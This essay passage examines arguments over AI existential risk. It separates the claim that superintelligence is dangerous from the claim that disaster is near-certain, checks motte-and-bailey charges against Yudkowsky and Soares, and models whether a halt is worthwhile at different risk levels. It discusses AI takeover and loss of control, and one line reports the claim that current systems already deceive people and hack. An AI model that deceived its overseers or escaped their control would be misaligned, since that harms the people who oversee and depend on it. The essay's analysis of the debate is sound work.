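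One critic compared Barnett's argument to saying that the Wright brothers couldn't have relied on technical knowledge because Leonardo da Vinci had already thought flight was possible. This is a good reply to the suggestion that modern arguments must be as thin as Eliot's, since an old idea can gain new support. But the critic turned out to agree with Barnett about the stronger claim, thinking that arguments a Victorian could follow might justify a risk of more than 5%, but probably not more than 50%, and "definitely not" more than 90%. Both were careful and wrote slowly, but they still confused a moderate risk with a probable disaster. They had disagreed for several rounds partly because Barnett used "doom" for the belief that disaster is more likely than not, while the critic took it more loosely.

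Another commenter found the simple argument, that building minds vastly smarter than ours seems dangerous, compelling on its own, and said no technical fact about current systems had changed their estimate more. The commenter wrote that when someone warns you of a flood, their understanding of hydrodynamics matters less than how sure they are of the water's direction and whether you are on low ground. In the same way, studying today's AI systems might teach us about as much about a superintelligence as studying a beetle's neurons would about whether a government will look after its citizens. Scholl makes a similar point in *All of Adam Scholl's Comments + Replies* about studying machine learning to find out what powerful systems want. He once studied how neurons encode information, and it didn't help him predict his girlfriend's behavior.

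The flood comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands technical detail for its own sake, but it doesn't answer Barnett's main point. He was asking how much evidence the stronger claim needs, and the reply is about what kind of evidence it needs. Villagers can reasonably leave their homes because a stranger says the river looks high. But if he says every house will be under water by midnight, they can fairly ask whether he has seen the dam break. He wouldn't need hydrodynamics to know that the houses will flood, but he would need more evidence than a high river.

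The point about beetles also creates a problem for people who hold the strong reading. Sabien says that MIRI's predictions are coming true, because current systems already deceive people and hack. Someone who counts this as confirmation can't also dismiss the good behaviour of current systems as irrelevant to superintelligence. Sabien and the commenter are different people, so neither has been inconsistent, but a reader who accepts both arguments would contradict themselves.

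A third reply was that the danger is common sense. The commenter quoted a rule from Lewis Carroll's *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, that drinking a lot from a bottle marked poison is "certain to disagree with you" eventually, and said this holds whether or not you know how the poison works. Carroll actually wrote "almost certain", so the commenter's version is slightly stronger. We trust the label because other people have drunk poison and chemists know what it does. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence. The same commenter made a better point, that no technical understanding of AI lets us predict that the companies' final products will be safe either. This is a strong objection to someone who is confident of safety, but it supports only Ruth's position.

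The most direct answer to Barnett's puzzle came from a commenter named Garrett Baker. He pointed out that the chance of disaster depends partly on whether superintelligence arrives soon. Suppose somebody has long been 95% sure that disaster would follow if it did, but gave its early arrival only a 5% chance. After watching AI improve, she raises the 5% to 90%. Her credence in disaster by this route goes from

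0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 to 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

Modern AI has then completely changed her forecast, but not her view of what a superintelligence would do. Baker is right that this is consistent. However, the strong reading is the 95%, which never changed and came from the older, abstract arguments, so Barnett can still ask what justified it.

He gave less evidence for the motte-and-bailey accusation itself. When a critic asked which people and statements he had in mind, he restated his position without naming any. Later, when somebody doubted that the main arguments for disaster are even presented as rooted in modern AI methods, he cited the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and noted that its prediction is unhedged. The announcement shows that Yudkowsky and Soares assert the bold claim, which nobody doubted, but not that they retreat to the modest one under pressure.

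### Sharing a concern as if it were obvious

Soares's essay on courage looks like better evidence for the charge. In the original wording, he advised people to share their concerns about AI "as if they're obvious and sensible", because listeners pick up on shame and react to it. Someone who is 90% sure of disaster could follow this advice and give listeners the impression that the 90% is obvious too.

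Two comments on the essay address this problem. One commenter disagrees with Soares on many subjects and doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but strongly agreed with his advice. The commenter suggested that the "obvious and sensible" position could instead be that there is a real way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and that society should do more about it. In the commenter's view, people should work out which position they have the courage to defend and then speak about it without embarrassment. Ruth could then call her own view obvious without adopting any of Omar's. Another reader had preordered the book and liked the essay, but didn't think the book's title was true.

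In the other comment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says he thinks it is generally a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. He thinks speakers should talk differently to people who agree, who disagree, who have never considered the matter, and who have heard about it but are unsure. If a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious, listeners will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they won't feel free to say "actually that's not obvious". Shlegeris tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". He admits that a blogger once criticized him for making weird beliefs sound obvious in a talk, when he had hoped the audience would push back.

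His advice would prevent most slides because it separates the easy claim from the hard one and lets the audience accept the first without accepting the second. It would also have helped the lecturer, who asked for a show of hands on the easy claim and never mentioned the harder one.

Soares replied that he wasn't telling anyone to pretend. He had mostly meant that people who worry about AI get lost in "turf wars" over whether the chance of disaster is 90% or only 25%, and so sound unsure when a politician asks how bad things look. He wanted them to begin with what they are confident about, which is that companies are recklessly trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. He also thought that people in Washington wrongly regard their worries as a fringe view. He has since changed the sentence to ask people to remember "how straightforward and sensible and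 widely supported the key elements are".

With this clarification, Soares applies "obvious" to something very close to the weak reading. Companies can be reckless even if things would probably turn out well, just as the walker would be reckless to run across the untested bridge. A speaker who is 90% sure of disaster slides to the strong reading if they say only that the situation is obviously reckless and then act as though the audience had accepted the 90%. They avoid the slide if, after describing the recklessness, they add, "I also think it will almost certainly kill us, and many people who share my worry disagree," because listeners can then tell the two claims apart.

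One of the statements Soares said he would like to hear begins by denying that the risk is tiny and continues, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." By saying "on my model", the speaker presents the estimate as their own. Heart disease causes about one in five deaths in the United States, so for this to be true of a typical American, the chance of being killed by AI would have to be above roughly 20%. Ruth couldn't honestly say it at 15%, but somebody at 30% could, without believing anything like the strong reading. A commenter noticed that Soares's good examples are nearly all about what "I" think, which leaves the other person free to disagree. One of Soares's bad examples begins "Well we can all agree", as the lecturer did.

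### Weighing the record

The clearest passage in favour of the charge is still in TIME, where Yudkowsky calls everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen". He applies "obvious" there to the strong reading, and to extinction as well. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, which objects to treating experts' shared beliefs as a substitute for evidence, quotes the passage at length. Two years after the TIME piece, Yudkowsky's co-author advised people to treat AI as "an obvious serious threat". Someone who read both passages could easily come to feel that extinction was as obvious as the threat.

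But the TIME passage is also the best evidence that Yudkowsky isn't deliberately switching between the two readings. He says there that he doesn't mean "maybe possibly some remote chance", which rules out the weak reading. Someone who wanted to switch would keep that reading available. He and Soares then put the strong reading in the title of their book and argued for it at length. Their arguments may be inadequate, as Kraus and others think, but because they argue for the strong reading, they aren't relying on readers' agreement with the weak one.

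Yudkowsky and Soares can also be criticized for calling a disputed forecast obvious, which is a fault even in someone who never slides from one reading to the other. They could drop the word "obvious" and keep their whole argument. Experts might disagree about a true forecast because the evidence could be hard to read before the event, but if the forecast were obviously true, most people who had studied the question ought to have noticed. So the disagreement among researchers is much stronger evidence against "It is obvious that everyone will die" than against "Everyone will die".

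Slides are more likely when other people repeat or react to the strong reading. Soares writes that when he and Yudkowsky sought praise for the book from people such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the biologist George Church, nearly all of them responded, with reactions ranging from "yep, this sure is an important issue" to "holy shit". Five of seven national security professionals praised it strongly. Soares takes this as evidence that people are ready to hear blunt warnings about the danger, which seems fair, although he admits that most people who work in AI declined to comment. But a person can praise an alarming book without believing its title. A campaigner who claimed that all these people expect everyone to die would be sliding, even if Soares had not.

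The same caution applies to his advice to ask dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't. This is a good question for his purpose in the essay, which is to show that there is "a real issue here". It would be misleading as support for near-certainty, because Hinton, who fits both descriptions, is less certain than Yudkowsky.

On this evidence, the accusation of motte-and-bailey fails against Yudkowsky and Soares. It would be justified against someone who defended the weak reading when challenged on the strong one, then went back to asserting the strong one. No doubt some proponents do this, as people do in every large argument. To show that a particular person did, a critic would need two or three passages by that person showing this sequence, and quotations from others in the movement wouldn't be enough.

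### The slide in the other direction

Critics can make the opposite mistake by refuting the claim that disaster is nearly certain and then concluding that there is little danger. If Omar's 98% estimate is wrong, the right number could still be anything from 0% to the low nineties.

Suppose Omar gives each of his four premises a credence of 0.95, which makes 0.81 in all. A critic argues brilliantly that wrong goals needn't be deadly ones, and Omar lowers his second premise to 0.50. His credence in disaster by this route is now

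0.95³ × 0.50 ≈ 0.43.

The critic has refuted near-certainty, but the remaining danger is still almost three times Ruth's estimate, and she considers even that level of danger far too high.

Nielsen believes that many people have made this kind of mistake by dismissing existential risk altogether because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would go rogue. But rogue AI is only one way for things to go badly, and he worries more about what people might do with systems that obey them. If rogue AI were implausible, the weak reading, which is about agents whose goals we are unsure of, would lose some support, but concern about AI in general would lose much less.

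The opening of *Against Doom & Pause AI* makes a related error. Gyges considers an argument that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, so the only rational response is a long or permanent ban. Gyges rejects the premise and says the conclusion is therefore wrong too. That doesn't follow, because the conclusion could be true for another reason. You might need a coat because it's snowing, even if it isn't raining. But Gyges doesn't call AI harmless and wants people to reduce its risks as they do in other sciences, so this is only a small part of the reverse slide.

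Other people move from the weak reading to the strong one by appealing to the burden of proof. They say they are not convinced that AI is dangerous, which may well be true, and then plan as though the danger were zero. Someone who was not convinced that AI is safe could just as well plan as though disaster were certain. Neither has given a reason for the probability they act on.

A critic could also run a motte-and-bailey by saying there is nothing to worry about and then, when someone objects, defending only the narrower claim that nobody has proved disaster to be nearly certain. Several critics in this debate take care not to do this. Bentham's Bulldog argues at length against the strong reading, but puts the risk at 2.6% and calls that appalling. Barnett says outright that he accepts the modest claim about risk and disputes only the stronger one.

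### A test for any text

Readers can check an article or a speech for either kind of slide by writing down a few things about it:

1. Find the statement that the writer expects everyone to accept. Note the lowest probability that would make it true, any condition attached to it, and whether it concerns lost control or death.
2. Find the conclusion, and note the same things about what it needs.
3. If the conclusion needs more, look for an argument that makes up the difference. If there is one, judge it on its merits. If there isn't, the writer has slid.
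4. To call it a motte-and-bailey, find a place where the same writer met an objection to the conclusion by defending only the first statement, and then went back to the conclusion.

Suppose the lecturer ends her talk by saying, "Nobody can check what a superintelligence would want, so building one would obviously be dangerous. The children in this room will not grow old." The table shows what the two claims require.

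| | "Building one would obviously be dangerous" | "The children in this room will not grow old" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | At least 1% | Close to 100% |
| Condition | Somebody builds a superintelligence | None |
| Outcome | Humans lose control | The children die |

She makes all four slides in two sentences. She goes from saying that something could happen to saying that it will, raises the probability, drops the condition, and changes the outcome from people losing power to people dying. She may have good arguments for each change, but she didn't give them, and her audience has agreed only to the first claim.

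In his TIME passage, by contrast, Yudkowsky asks readers to accept that death is nearly certain under present conditions. That is already the strong reading, so he does not slide into it from the weak one. Readers can judge directly whether his arguments for it are good enough.

The test also applies to critics. A critic might say, "Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would kill us, so the children have nothing to fear from it." The first half of that sentence could be true even if the chance of it killing us were 40%, and few parents would dismiss a risk that high.

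## Whether calls to stop building need the strong reading

Suppose the lecturer had ended her talk by saying that we must stop building superintelligence. Her slide from the weak reading to the strong one would do harm only if her advice depended on the strong reading. If a 15% risk is reason enough to stop, Ruth and Omar should both support a halt, and the lecturer could drop her forecast without changing her advice.

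### Stopping at 25% and at 90%

In the comments on his MIRI essay on courage, Soares argues that people in the "turf wars" agree that the race is reckless and that "Earth would be way better off if we stopped", whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or above 90%. Similarly, bus passengers who disagree about whether the brakes have a 25% or 90% chance of failing can still agree to ask the driver to pull over.

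A commenter replied that, from the 25% point of view, the people campaigning for a stop make things much worse in many possible futures. So the commenter couldn't honestly tell an official that the race should stop without saying what kind of stop they meant. The commenter compared the campaigners to leftists in Iran who argued confidently that the Shah's rule should end. The leftists may have been right about the Shah, but his rule could end in very different ways, and the government that replaced him crushed the left.

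Another commenter complained that many people privately wish AI companies would stop, but are so afraid of a harmful stop that they tell outsiders stopping is naive. The first commenter admitted to sometimes doing this, and now tries to say more often, "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this".

Both sides think it would be better if nobody were building superintelligence, but they disagree about whether to join a campaign to stop it. Someone can hold that belief without joining. Soares gives, as one example of plain speaking, a person who says nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence but is building it anyway because they expect to do it better than the next company. That person's position is consistent, though they may be wrong about their own abilities.

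### From "serious risk" to "do not build"

Anyone who wants to get from a serious risk to a halt needs four more premises:

1. The outcome would be bad enough to justify large sacrifices.
2. People would not lose too much by waiting.
3. A halt would hold.
4. The delay would lower the risk.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise if the outcome is extinction. The premise is less clear for disempowerment, which some people would mind much less. It also depends on whose lives count, since someone who cares about everybody who might be born in the next million years will give up much more to avoid extinction than someone who cares only about people alive today.

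People would also die during a halt. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 620 million over ten years. A superintelligence with good goals might save many of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he also has a commercial reason to stress the benefits. These deaths count against a halt only to the extent that building a superintelligence would be likely to save people rather than kill everyone.

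A halt is hard to enforce because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. Each company may therefore keep going even if all of them would prefer a general halt, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Governments have the same problem. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he holds that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. But a treaty may still be unlikely, and a halt that only careful developers obeyed would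 leave the work to less careful ones. Bostrom adds that a halt with an exemption for national security could push the work into the military, where fewer outsiders could check it.

Amodei relies mostly on the fourth premise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he believes "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment. Bostrom warns that a delay could also raise the risk. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers might make a sudden leap when it ended, and nobody would have had practice with the systems in between. He thinks a pause would do the most good late, when developers have the system but haven't yet released it widely, because they could then study the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that this is when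 a mistake could be fatal.

### The same halt at 3%, 25% and 95%

Suppose governments are considering a ten-year halt, and everyone accepts the following invented numbers. The halt has a 60% chance of holding. If it holds, it halves the risk. If it fails, less careful developers take over and ruin one in ten of the futures that would otherwise have gone well. Finally, people would accept 2 extra percentage points of risk to avoid waiting ten years. If the disaster were only half as bad, the same wait would be worth 4 points to them. The gain from trying the halt is then

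h × d × p − (1 − h) × b × (1 − p) − h × c,

where p is the risk without a halt, h is the chance that the halt holds (0.6), d is the share of the risk it removes (0.5), b is the share of good futures that a failed halt ruins (0.1), and c is the cost of waiting (0.02). For someone who puts the risk at 25%, this is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.033.

Attempting the halt therefore has the same benefit as cutting the risk by 3.3 percentage points. The table shows this benefit, in percentage points, at three levels of risk, first with these numbers and then with some of them changed.

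| | Risk of 3% | Risk of 25% | Risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | −4.2 | +3.3 | +27.1 |
| The halt has only a 30% chance of holding | −6.9 | −2.1 | +13.3 |
| It removes only a tenth of the risk | −4.9 | −2.7 | +4.3 |
| A failed halt ruins three in ten good futures | −11.9 | −2.7 | +26.7 |
| Waiting costs 10 points | −9.0 | −1.5 | +22.3 |
| The halt is sure to hold and removes all the risk | +1.0 | +23.0 | +93.0 |

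At a 25% risk, any one of the four unfavourable changes makes the halt a mistake. People who agree on the risk can therefore disagree about the policy without either side being careless. The commenter's worry about harmful stops corresponds to the (1 − p) term in the formula, which is the chance that things would go well without a halt. A botched halt could spoil 75 futures in every hundred at a 25% risk, but only five at 95%.

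At 95%, no single change in the table reverses the answer. Making all four unfavourable changes together would produce a loss of 1.2 points, but only because the formula counts waiting as a harm, whereas someone who expects superintelligence to kill them would welcome ten more years.

At 3%, the halt has to be almost perfect to be worth trying. Binder (2021) used a different model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The strongest claim Ruth can hold fixed is that the risk is at least 1%. That is a good reason to pay for research and outside inspections, as Chappell recommends in arguing for precaution, but it doesn't establish that anyone should stop building. With the starting numbers, the halt breaks even at a risk of about 15%, which is Ruth's actual estimate, so she would have to study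 the details of the halt before deciding.

Soares is right that 25% is enough to call the race reckless and to wish that everyone would stop. But the commenter is also right that it isn't enough to justify endorsing a halt before knowing how it would work. Omar can endorse a much wider range of halts.

### Bostrom's case for building anyway

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will soon die without it. He argues that everyone alive today will die unless something changes, and that superintelligence might cure ageing.

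His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it gives people more years on average when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. At a 95% risk, the remaining 5% chance of 1,400 years is still worth 70 years, so the model favours building. Suppose Omar thinks that losing control would mean immediate death for everyone. At 98%, he would refuse to build, but only just. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6% and Omar ought to build too. So even the strong reading doesn't support a halt without some premise about what people stand to gain.

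Bostrom then allows for waiting. Delay is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research saves more years of life, on average, than people lose by dying in the meantime. The best delay in years is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the present risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are people's yearly chances of dying before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). A negative answer means no delay. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. The model then recommends building at once when the risk is 3%, waiting about 2.8 years when it is 25%, and waiting about 15.5 years when it is 95%. Very slow research can shorten the best delay, because there is less to wait for.

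The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 33%. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also cover people who value each future year 3% less than the one before. With a 50% risk and no research progress, those people should never build superintelligence, whereas people who value all years equally should build it immediately.

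Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards a powerful system, then be ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before releasing it fully. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead for this pause, since the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he admits that leads are now only a few months. An international prohibition could last much longer, and he worries that it might become permanent. He also says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy on its own.

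The model's measure of success is easier to attack than its arithmetic. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of people who die. A plan that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would produce an average of 42 years, so it would score higher in the model than leaving everyone alone. Nearly everybody would find that monstrous. The model also leaves out people who haven't been born, as Bostrom acknowledges. He showed in 2003 that if they count, even a very long delay could be best, provided it lowered the risk of extinction. A reply in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends studying the interests of living people separately, as one part of a more complex ethical view. That seems reasonable, but then nobody should treat 97% as an acceptable risk before adding the other parts. Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead*,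 where he reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI development, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### What people have signed

Most people who sign public warnings about AI don't commit to the strong reading, even when they ask for a ban. The table compares five public appeals with the proposal in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

| Appeal | What its supporters ask for | Reading it commits them to |
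|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's statement, May 2023 | The world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. | Weak |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. | Weak at most |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to create the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. | Weak |
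| State lawmakers' statement, September 2026 | An immediate agreement among AI companies on how to pace their work. | Weak |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower improvement in AI capabilities, outside evaluators inside companies, and coordination between companies and then governments. | Weak |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, September 2025 | A worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. | Strong |

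Leaders of AI companies have been more willing to sign a warning than a call for restrictions. According to the FAQ *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only one to support the six-month pause proposed in March 2023. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which asked for no restrictions. People can call a risk a priority without expecting disaster soon or asking anyone to stop building, just as a city can prioritize earthquakes without expecting one this year or telling residents to move out.

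The 2025 statement is the best evidence that people can call for a halt without accepting the strong reading. It gives no probability of disaster and calls for a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, so Ruth could sign it with a 15% estimate of disaster if she thought the ban would hold. Someone could even sign mainly because they think the public should decide, without believing that the danger is great.

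"Pacing the Frontier" is more cautious, though its signatories work at the companies building the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, puts their number at 1,224 and stresses that they aren't asking anyone to slow down now. They want the means to do so "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They are asking governments to make the enforcement premise true before anybody has to rely on it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories don't agree with each other. The letter may have been able to attract them all because people can support creating the means to slow down without agreeing on when to use them.

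The state lawmakers come closer to the strong reading. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they say that coordinated pacing is likely the only thing "capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They need not mean that a catastrophe is coming, though the wording can sound that way. A vaccine, for example, may be the only way to prevent a disease that most people would never have caught, and elsewhere the lawmakers write of eliminating a risk.

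Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much more than the others, and their proposal depends more on their forecast. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. A long ban on research gives up more benefits than a two-year slowdown and is harder to enforce, so someone who puts the risk at 25% could reasonably support the slowdown and oppose the ban. That person might also support the ban if they counted future generations and trusted governments to enforce it, though near-certainty would make the ban much easier to justify.

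Amodei rejects near-certainty more openly in his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says the danger depends on how people build and govern AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. The year or two of careful work that Amodei recommends could be enough to make building reasonable if he is right, but the companies could do that work and still have no good reason to go ahead if Mowshowitz is right.
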